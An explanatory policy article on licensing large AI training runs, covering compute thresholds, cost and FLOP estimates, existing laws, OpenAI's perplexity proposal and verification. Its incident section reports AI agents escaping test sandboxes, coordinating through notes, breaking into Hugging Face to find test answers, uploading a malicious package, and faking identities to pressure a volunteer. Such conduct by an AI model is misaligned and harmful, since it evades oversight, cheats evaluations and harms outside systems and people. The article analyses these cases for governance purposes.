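# Licensing large AI training runs with the burden of proof on developers

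## What a training licence is and why some want one

A training licence is permission that a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) must get from a regulator before starting a training run above a certain size. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or substantially improves one. In stricter versions of licensing, the developer would carry the burden of proof, so a run could not start if the evidence left its safety undecided. The idea entered American policy debate in 2023. By December 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all had laws on the most capable models, but those laws did not require training licences.

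Supporters want a check at the training stage because a model can do damage before its developer releases it. In 2026, several companies disclosed that models under test had entered outsiders' computer systems, which lends the argument some support.

### Large training runs

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) divides the process of making an advanced model into three stages: setting up the hardware, training, and deployment. At the start of training, the model's internal values, called weights, are random, and it can do nothing useful. It gains abilities as thousands of specialised chips process enormous quantities of data and adjust the weights. Developers usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens behaviour that scores well.

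The usual measure of a run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it takes. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, lists Grok 4, from Elon Musk's AI company, as the largest known run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. Companies seldom publish these figures, so larger runs may well have taken place. The computation behind leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, so what counts as large changes quickly. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single site could by then repeat the training of GPT-4, the leading model of early 2023, more than twenty times a month.

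A rough cost follows from the size:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second of one chip × share of the peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) applies this formula to a chip that peaks at 9.89×10^14 FLOP per second and rents for $1.50 to $3 an hour. If the chips reach 30% of their peak and cost $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 94 million chip-hours, or 100,000 chips working for 39 days, and costs about $190 million. A run the size of Grok 4's would cost more than $900 million. *The price of the frontier* (Poleg) charts estimates that count wear on hardware instead of rent. By those estimates, the most expensive run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4. Developers also pay for research staff, which Epoch AI put at 29–49% of the cost of developing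 a model in 2024, and for energy, which it put at 2–6%.

Few organisations can spend on this scale. Epoch AI tracks the computing power of five leading developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. The run that produces a named product is only the last step in their work. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which roughly $500 million went to the final runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Final runs took about 12% of such spending at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese firms. A licence that covered only the final run of a commercial model would therefore miss most of these companies' computing, including the work behind the most serious incident of 2026.

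### How a licence differs from other rules

*Certified Safe* (2024) gives a detailed example of a training licence, modelled mainly on how the US government certifies aircraft types. Any developer planning a run above a high compute threshold would need a "Training Authorization". The application would describe the model, give a timetable, estimate how the model's abilities will grow during training, and verify that agreed safety and security measures are in place. The regulator would then monitor the run.

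A release licence is official permission that a developer needs before offering a finished model to users, much as a drug company needs Food and Drug Administration approval before selling a new medicine. The scheme in *Certified Safe* also includes one. The United States does not currently require release licences. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their most powerful models before public release (Fortune, 2026), but such an agreement is a licence only if the evaluator can also block the release.

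Both kinds of licence require the developer to wait for approval, unlike weaker instruments. Most examples of these weaker instruments come from existing laws as of December 2026.

*Notification* means telling the authorities. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model's training passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The provider can keep training in the meantime. Providers of such models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, August 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*).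 Even with these powers, the default is that providers may proceed without prior approval.

*Registration* puts the developer's name on an official list. New York has opened registration for large developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. The state's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation.

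California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish their frameworks for managing serious risks, and all developers the law covers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement in which companies, which hold most of the technical knowledge, design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies gain ways to check them. The paper presents SB 53 partly as a way to generate evidence for later laws, since acting early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed.

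In an *audit*, an outside examiner checks a company that is already operating. Illinois's SB 315 was signed in July 2026 and takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

*Liability* applies only after harm has occurred. If a model damages someone's systems, they can sue the developer for negligence, and a court can order compensation. The risk of being sued may make developers more careful, but no official reviews the plan for a training run before it starts.

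### The proposals of 2023 and the reason for acting early

The American discussion began in Congress in April 2023, when Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, told a Senate Armed Services subcommittee that the country needed a licensing regime covering the models companies were building and the computing power they used. On 16 May Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, proposed to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. In September Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework in which an independent oversight body would license companies that develop advanced models. Congress did not enact it. Altman later turned against the idea, telling the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release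 would be disastrous for the American lead in AI.

These early proposals were vague about what exactly needed permission. Matheny spoke of models under construction, but he wanted security guarantees before deployment. The Blumenthal–Hawley licence applied to the company, not to any particular training run. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) distinguished a licence to deploy a frontier model widely from a licence to develop one, which it discussed more tentatively, and noted that either could cover the activity or the firm.

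Anderljung and colleagues argue for licensing development because someone may steal or leak a model before a rule that begins at deployment would apply. Developers also use models before public launch, with paid testers and among their own staff, which blurs the line between development and deployment. A company may never release a model, but use it in-house to produce inventions or software that it then sells. Anderljung and colleagues add that oversight of development would let a regulator see what is coming. They suggest that licence conditions include security against theft, registers of risks and incidents, and a risk assessment before each new run.

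They thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, where other approaches seem inadequate. They did not want it introduced immediately, and warned that requiring it for the models of 2023 could burden developers more than the danger warranted.

An obvious reply to the argument is that a release licence can also depend on how the model was trained. Smith describes a version in which the developer needs permission only to deploy, but gets it only if it trained the model safely and securely. A company that wanted to sell its model would then have good reason to guard it from the first day. But refusing a release licence does not bring back a stolen model, and the threat of refusal does not deter a developer that has no plans to release.

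There is little public evidence of theft. Anderljung and colleagues point to LLaMA, a model whose weights Meta gave in February 2023 to researchers who applied for them. Within a week, users had posted the weights online. But Meta had already given the weights to outsiders, so a release licence could have covered that case. Theft from a training cluster, which worries Smith most, is plausible but so far has little documentation. There is better evidence that a model can matter a great deal before the public can use it. Fortune reported that when Anthropic announced its Mythos model in the spring of 2026, it judged the model so good at hacking that it released it only to a small group of trusted organisations.

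### The incidents of 2026

The containment failures of 2026 are more informative. In each, a model under test took unauthorised action against people or systems outside the laboratory.

A regulator could have prevented these break-ins by refusing permission to train the models, but it is hard to see what evidence would have justified a refusal. Anthropic's own audits, which examined models after training, gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. A regulator reading a plan for an untrained model would have known less. So the realistic test is whether conditions attached to a permit would have changed the outcome.

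OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces a break-in by AI agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to reinforcement learning runs in May and June. The runs were for research models that OpenAI did not intend to release. The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks inside sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents in an internal service for distributing software packages. On 26 May an agent got the service to fetch material from the internet, which was off limits. Other agents picked up these methods and shared them. Some OpenAI staff noticed the internet access in late May, but the people who later handled the security response did not grasp what it meant. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised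 an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff decided that they did not need to stop the evaluation then under way. OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July and resumed testing. Agents broke into Hugging Face between 10 and 12 July, during a cybersecurity evaluation, largely in search of answers to their test questions.

A release licence would not have covered any of this, because the model mainly responsible was for internal research only. A training licence would have applied if the run was large enough to need one. OpenAI describes the model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its leading models at the time.

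An inspection of the sandbox before training probably would not have found the weakness, because OpenAI had tested the sandbox itself and the agents got out through flaws that nobody had known about. Conditions that apply during the run look more promising. OpenAI calculates that its present system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running on these evaluations. A rule to halt a run after unexplained internet access would have applied from 26 May, over six weeks before agents entered Hugging Face. Such a halt is practicable, since OpenAI itself later paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

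None of these conditions needs a permit, though. A legislature could write monitoring and stopping rules into an ordinary security law and fine companies that break them. A permit adds a check of the arrangements by somebody outside the company before the run begins, and the company may not start unless they are in place. The value of this depends on how good the check is.

Most of the other cases have less to do with training. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and a fourth later. All four took place in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python programmers install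 software, and 15 real systems ran it. Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, meaning failures in the model's own conduct. It withdrew much of that judgement in September, after finding that models had explained away strong evidence that their targets were real. It still believes that none of the four incidents would have happened in properly isolated environments. A rule on test environments would have addressed the immediate cause, but a training licence would have done so only if its conditions extended to later testing.

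Google and Meta had similar incidents. Moon (2026), in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, reported a case caused by a testing partner's misconfiguration. Meta's model also got out through a configuration error, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). In August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter about the Meta incident, calling for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure duties. Those remedies fit the misconfiguration cases better than a training licence does.

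Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions that OpenAI paused another model before release after it left its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. Less is public about this case. A release licence might eventually have covered the model, but it left the sandbox before a licence would have been required.

The British case has the least to do with licensing developers, because a government body ran the tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one exercise in July 2026. In 10 of them, agents took 19 actions beyond what the test allowed, 17 of them by Mythos 5. One agent invented false identities to pressure a volunteer programmer into accepting malicious code, but the programmer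 refused. No model escaped a sandbox in this case, and no condition on a developer's training run would have governed AISI's choice of settings. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access case by case.

This complicates licensing of either kind. A regulator that wants proof of safety will ask for tests of dangerous abilities, and nearly all of these break-ins happened during such tests. Without strict rules for testing that also bind the regulator's own laboratories, a licensing scheme could lead to more break-ins.

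### Permission before training in current law

None of the four laws described above makes a developer obtain permission before a training run. They could bring an incident like OpenAI's to official notice only after it had happened. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act cannot do even that, because its research exemption covers such testing, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026). If they are right, the Act has the gap that Anderljung and colleagues described in 2023. Reuters (December 2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, said that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. In the United States, the federal bills of 2026 were still proposals on 4 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026).

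China comes closer to requiring a licence, but for release rather than training. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for services open to the public that can influence public opinion. In practice, this works much like a release licence. The Measures exempt organisations that develop such systems without offering them to the public in China, so they impose no general duty to seek permission before training.

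A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences led by Zhou Hui proposed going further in August 2023. Its draft Model AI Law would require a government permit to develop or provide any kind of AI on a "negative list", while activities off the list would need only a filing. Because the permit covers development, it could operate as a training licence, although the trigger would be the kind of AI and not the size of the training run. The draft is an academic proposal with no legal force. The government's own plans are less specific. In November 2026 China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng (November 2026) reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*.

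## Which training runs would need a licence, and how a regulator would find them

Most proposals for training licences set a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a run needs a licence. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists the advantages. All training requires computation, and a developer can estimate the amount before starting and an inspector can verify it afterwards. The advance estimate matters most for a licence, because the regulator must know whether a run needs permission before there is a model to test. Large runs are also expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies.

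### Estimating the size of a run

For a language model, a short formula gives a good estimate:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, mostly its weights. Tokens are the words and word fragments that developers split text into. To predict one token, a model performs roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter.

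Meta published both figures for Llama 3.1 405B, a model it released in July 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05×10^11) × (1.56×10^13) ≈ 3.8×10^25 FLOP

That puts the run above a threshold of 10^25 but below one of 10^26. To reach 10^26 with a model of the same size, Meta would have needed to train it on about 41 trillion tokens.

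Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, so training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. Using the full parameter count would give about 6×10^25 FLOP and wrongly put the run above a 10^25 threshold.

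### Lines at 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26

The best-known compute thresholds differ by a factor of a hundred. At the chip rental prices and speeds used earlier, a training run costs $190 million at 10^26 FLOP, about $19 million at 10^25 and about $1.9 million at 10^24.

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington advocacy group, proposed the lowest threshold in a model bill it drafted in 2024. The bill sorted AI systems into tiers of low, medium, high and extremely high concern, with the medium tier starting at 10^24 FLOP. Only the two higher tiers required a permit, so a developer that crossed 10^24 FLOP would come to the regulator's attention but would not have to wait for approval.

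*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, would require a training licence at 10^25 FLOP. Applicants would have to present plans for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting down a system that proves too dangerous. Developers who build on a licensed model would need a separate licence, granted automatically if they add no significant capability. The EU uses the same threshold, but only to trigger notification and the duties that follow from it.

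Most American measures use a threshold of 10^26 operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used it for a reporting duty and set a much lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order, but New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure for disclosure. The bill that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 uses it to decide which developers must go through a federal evaluation programme before they deploy a model, which is closer to a release licence. Because the figure was first used for reporting, it may not be the right threshold, or a low enough one, for requiring permission.

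David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thinks a threshold of 10^25 FLOP is much too low. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that it is about 100 times below the leading models, which he put at roughly 10^27 FLOP, and would burden smaller developers to the advantage of richer ones. He has a point about who would be covered, since a well-funded start-up can afford a $19 million run. But his figure for the leading models fits poorly with what is known about Anthropic, one of the leading companies. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, and many took far less, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, so a licence that began at 10^26 would have missed most of them.

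### What counts towards the total

There is no agreed way to count. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* notes that published estimates usually cover only the final pretraining run, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. The EU's AI Act counts everything meant to improve the model before deployment, including the generation of synthetic data, which is training material written by other models. California's SB 53 adds later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original run. (Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples.)

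An invented case shows how much a training run's measured compute depends on which steps are counted. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 400 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens, 5 trillion of them written by a larger model with a trillion parameters. The developer then fine-tunes the model on 50 billion more tokens. In reinforcement learning, the model writes 10 trillion tokens of attempted solutions and learns from all of them. The developer had also abandoned an earlier attempt a third of the way through. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six.

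| What the rule counts | Running total (FLOP) | Over 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 7.20×10^25 | No |
| + fine-tuning | 7.21×10^25 | No |
| + learning steps in reinforcement learning | 9.61×10^25 | No |
| + writing the attempted solutions | 1.04×10^26 | Yes |
| + writing the synthetic data | 1.14×10^26 | Yes |
| + the abandoned attempt | 1.38×10^26 | Yes |

Fine-tuning has little effect on whether training a model requires a licence. Reinforcement learning determines whether it does, but only if the rule counts the operations used to generate the model's attempts as well as those used to learn from them.

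A rule that counts only the computation used in pretraining leaves out reinforcement learning, which can also use a great deal. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began during reinforcement learning. This phase takes so much computation because the model learns so little from each attempt. In pretraining, as Dwarkesh Patel explains in *Thinking through how pretraining vs RL learn*, every token gives the model a correction. In reinforcement learning, the model may write tens of thousands of tokens before it gets a single reward. If the model has probability p of producing the right answer, seeing the answer provides −log p bits of information, while learning only whether its own attempt was right provides at most −p log p − (1−p) log(1−p). When p is 1 in 100,000, seeing the answer provides about 17 bits, and learning whether the attempt was right provides less than 0.0002.

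Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is harder to handle. Training a student model with 30 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens takes only 9×10^23 FLOP, which is below even CAIP's medium tier. If a teacher with a trillion parameters generated all those tokens, including the computation it used raises the total to about 1.1×10^25 FLOP. But the teacher often belongs to another company, and the student's developer may not know how many operations it used. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 avoided this problem by covering models distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million.

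ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they could not follow closely. Distillation accounts for only part of the benefit of following. Followers also copy efficient methods that the leaders have already tested and get more from the same computation, which no method of counting operations would measure.

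A rule based on the final model's abilities has little reason to count abandoned runs, because they leave nothing in that model. Counting every experiment would also greatly inflate the totals, since final runs are a small share of research computing. But an abandoned or purely internal model can do damage while it exists, as the Hugging Face case showed. It makes more sense to require a licence for any single run that is large enough, whatever the developer plans to do with the result, than to add failed runs to the next model's total.

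The definition of "single run" also needs to cover a developer who stops at 9×10^25 FLOP, saves the weights and continues under a new name to avoid needing a licence. Counting all the computation that contributed to the current weights would close this loophole, but it would also require a licence from a student who downloads a very large open model and trains it for an afternoon. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a sensible compromise. It treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3×10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million.

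### Whether size still indicates ability

One objection to the whole method, even with a perfect count, is that pretraining computation has become a poor guide to what a model can do. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives the standard example. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was very large, but many observers found it disappointing. GPT-5, released in the summer of 2025, was better, though Epoch AI estimates that it used less pretraining computation. OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning was a cheaper way to improve performance, and it did not have enough chips to scale up pretraining much further.

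Transformer treated this as a pause, and later events support that reading. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining at OpenAI has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3. Still, for almost three years a rule based on pretraining would have shown little change at the company while its models learned to reason through hard problems. Counting reinforcement learning deals with part of the objection, but it doesn't account for better methods, which let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations.

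Supporters usually reply that a threshold is only a filter. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* accepts that computation is an imprecise measure of danger, and recommends using it only to decide which models deserve a closer look. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, the regulator can establish that it is harmless and let the run proceed, perhaps on the basis of a short form.

That is a good answer for models that the filter picks up needlessly. It does much less for dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody looks at them. A filter works only if it is set low enough to miss very little, and a lower setting means more applications. The AI Act reduces the problem by presuming that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP have "high impact capabilities", while also letting the Commission designate smaller models that match them. It would be difficult to do the same with a training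 licence, because by the time officials can see that a small model is unusually capable, its developer has already trained it.

### How quickly a fixed line goes out of date

The right compute threshold falls as training methods improve. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites research finding that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling training computation every nine months. At that rate, a developer two and a half years from now could use 10^25 FLOP to match a model trained today with 10^26. Epoch AI uses its own index of model capabilities to attribute part of AI progress to better software and part to more computation.

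The price of using AI models has fallen even faster. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was dropping about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. These figures do not translate directly into a new threshold because they do not measure the cost of training, but they suggest that abilities confined to a few expensive systems one year can be widely affordable the next.

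If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, a fixed threshold set at the size of today's largest run will be 25 times smaller than the largest run in two years, and many more companies will have crossed it. Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on what the licence is for. A regulator that wants to keep supervising a particular ability, such as skill in designing pathogens, must lower it as training methods improve. A regulator that only wants to examine models more capable than any before them can raise it.

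Legislators have tried to plan for this in opposite ways. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* compares two versions of SB 1047. The May 2024 version covered any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, as well as any model reasonably expected to perform as well as a 10^26 FLOP model of 2024, so more models would have come under the bill as methods improved. The final version dropped the performance test and required that the run also cost more than $100 million, so falling prices would have removed models from its scope. Under Denain and Wu's assumptions about chips, a run of 10^26 FLOP drops below $100 million once the rent falls to about $1.07 per chip-hour, compared with $1.50 at the low end of their range for current rents.

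The final version also let a state agency choose new compute thresholds from 2027, but fixed the $100 million threshold in the statute, so only the legislature could change it. For a licence, it might be wiser to let the regulator change that figure. A regulator can revise a number far faster than a legislature can, and an outdated number does more harm in a rule that forbids a run than in one that only requires a report.

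### Capability and company size

A law could instead define the models it covers by what they can do. Executive Order 14110 included such a definition alongside its numerical one. It covered models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or carrying out powerful cyberattacks. A definition based on capabilities addresses the concern more directly than a count of operations, but it is hard to apply when developers must seek permission before training, because the model does not exist yet.

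Forecasts help only to some extent, because a model's average error falls quite smoothly as training computation increases, while practical skills can appear abruptly. Early versions of GPT-3 were almost useless at arithmetic until training reached about 2×10^22 FLOP, when their scores jumped. Some researchers attribute such jumps to tests that give no credit for a near miss. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* argues that the jump is still real for anyone who needs the right answer, since near misses are often worthless in practice.

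A workable version would test the developer's existing models. If its best model scored above a set level on dangerous tasks, or on a broad measure such as Epoch AI's index, the developer would need a licence for its next substantial run. This rule would cover a company that gets strong results from modest computation. It would miss a newcomer with no earlier model, so the regulator would also need a compute threshold.

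Company size is the easiest trigger to apply. The RAISE Act's $500 million revenue test, for example, needs no technical judgement, and it shields small firms from duties they could not afford. But a new laboratory could spend a billion dollars of investors' money on training before it had any revenue. That gap may be tolerable in a disclosure law, but in a licensing scheme it would exempt the sort of developer whose work regulators know least about. Spending on computing would therefore be a better measure than revenue.

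### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring a model's progress through how well it predicts text. The measure is perplexity, or its logarithm, which researchers also call loss:

log-perplexity = average of −log(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

A lower number means better prediction. With natural logarithms, a value of 0.69 means the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

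In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on the company's internal code. Below 0.8, models acquired what he calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and a model at about 0.76 began solving important open problems. He expects more such abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to today's method of monitoring models' written reasoning.

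Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that the test for passing the first limit focus on whether humans can still monitor the models. The plan is an agreement among companies, with no regulator. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date.

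One clear advantage of perplexity over a count of operations is that it stays the same if a developer finds a way to train an equally good predictor with a tenth of the computation. Perplexity could also serve as a hold point, a stage at which work must stop until the developer passes a check. A licence might allow pretraining to continue down to a loss of 0.70, say, and require fresh approval to go further. Developers track loss throughout a run, so they would know when they were getting close to the limit.

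Pachocki concedes that companies use different test texts and training data, that perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about, and that nobody knows how low it can go. Mowshowitz adds that companies divide text into tokens differently, which changes the scores. A regulator could avoid the token problem by measuring loss per byte of text, on a secret sample that no developer had trained on.

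The most serious weakness is that perplexity does not reflect reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, pressed this point on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed shared measures, but argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He compared loss with scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, and IT之家 reports the results:

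| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was considerably more capable. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

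Kaplan also warns that developers could manipulate the measure once something depended on it, and that a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning. He thinks this could make models less safe, because badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximise its score instead of doing the task properly. He cites partial evidence from Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, in which larger models did better. The smallest of the four models he compares, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67 (lower is better). He cautions that larger models are also better at recognising a test, which could explain some of the difference.

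Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has its own reasons to prefer some limits over others. But the strongest evidence here comes from OpenAI's models, and Pachocki had already admitted the underlying problem. Using perplexity as the only trigger for a licence would repeat the mistake of counting pretraining alone. Perplexity could still be useful beside a count of total training computation, since it detects better pretraining methods and the count detects heavy reinforcement learning. Kaplan would rather combine capability scores taken after all training, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, resident outside auditors, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build its successor. Most of these need a finished model, so they could inform a decision about the next run but not about the run that produced that model.

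### Checking declared runs

An inspector can check a declared total against two independent estimates. The first applies the formula above to the numbers of parameters and tokens. The second uses hardware records, working backwards through the earlier cost formula from the number of chips and how long they ran.

Leaked data analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis and cited by Transformer suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 peaks at 3.12×10^14 FLOP per second. Running constantly at that speed for 95 days, the chips would have performed 6.4×10^25 FLOP. At a third of that speed, which is more realistic, they would have performed 2.1×10^25. The number of chips and the length of the run are therefore enough to show that it stayed below 10^26 FLOP. An inspector would also need the company's logs of how much of the chips' capacity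 was used to decide whether the run exceeded a threshold of 3×10^25.

Logs can be false, so Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed a stronger check. Chips would occasionally record snapshots of the weights during training. The developer would hand over its data and code, and an inspector would repeat short stretches of the computation to check whether one snapshot led to the next. This would expose a developer that had understated how much training it did or substituted different data, but it would require access to some of the company's most valuable secrets.

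### Noticing undeclared runs

A regulator looking for undeclared runs would have to start with the chips. At the speeds assumed here, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 43,000 modern chips for 90 days. With cooling and networking, they might draw 60 megawatts. Very few companies make such chips, so a register of who owns them and where they are could be fairly complete for new sales, although it would miss smuggled chips and older stock. A newcomer that acquired 43,000 of them would be easy to notice.

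ControlAI would add a licence for computing sites. Any cloud provider or data centre with more than 10^17 FLOP per second would have to track its hardware and verify its customers' identities. That threshold is very low, equivalent to about 100 modern chips, which would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP. A low threshold makes it harder to split a run among many small sites, but it would also cover many data centres that have no part in frontier AI. Executive Order 14110 set its interim reporting threshold for computing clusters a thousand times higher, at 10^20 FLOP per second.

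Cloud providers know who rents their chips, how many they rent and for how long, and could report any customer whose use approached the threshold. But a customer can spread its work over several providers, or rent through several companies. Google is both a cloud provider and a frontier developer, so some of its reports would be about itself. A provider can also see that chips are heavily used without easily being able to tell what they are used for. Reinforcement learning is especially easy to mistake for ordinary service to users, because in both cases the chips spend much of their time generating text.

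The same difficulty makes a chip register least effective against the largest developers. Transformer quotes an estimate that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. At the speeds assumed above, those chips could perform about 4.7×10^27 operations a year, enough for more than 40 runs of 10^26 FLOP. An undeclared run would not stand out among experiments and service to customers. To find one, inspectors would need to see the company's internal schedules and stored weights, and to talk to its staff. Employees who know about a hidden run may be the best source, so whistleblower protection is part of the monitoring system.

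None of these records would show that a model was dangerous, or that it had been trained on another company's outputs. They would also become less useful as the threshold fell. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs only about 430 chips for 90 days, and thousands of organisations could assemble that many. If better methods allow runs of that size to produce dangerous abilities, a regulator can lower the threshold much more easily than it can find the runs that exceed it.

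## What it means to put the burden of proof on the developer

A regulator often has incomplete evidence when it decides whether to license a planned training run. Supporters of strict licensing want any gaps in that evidence to count against the developer. They usually say that the developer should carry the burden of proof, but that phrase combines four choices, and a law could settle each of them differently.

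### Four choices in one phrase

The *burden of production* is the duty to put forward evidence, which here means running tests, describing the safeguards and handing over the results. Most proposals give this work mainly to the developer, which has the staff, the chips and the records.

The *burden of persuasion* lies with the party that loses if the evidence leaves the question undecided. A law could require a developer to produce all the evidence without placing this burden on it. The developer would hand over its test results, and the regulator would have to use them to prove that the run was too dangerous.

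The *standard of proof* is how convincing the evidence must be. In most American civil cases, a party has to show that its claim is more likely true than not. Some civil claims require "clear and convincing" evidence, and a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. A licensing law could use one of these standards or set a maximum probability of disaster.

The *default outcome* is what happens if the regulator does not decide in time. Suppose a law makes developers prove safety but lets a run begin if the regulator has not decided within 90 days. A regulator with too few staff would then let most runs begin without a decision. If the law instead refused a run when the deadline passed, the same staff shortage would block most runs.

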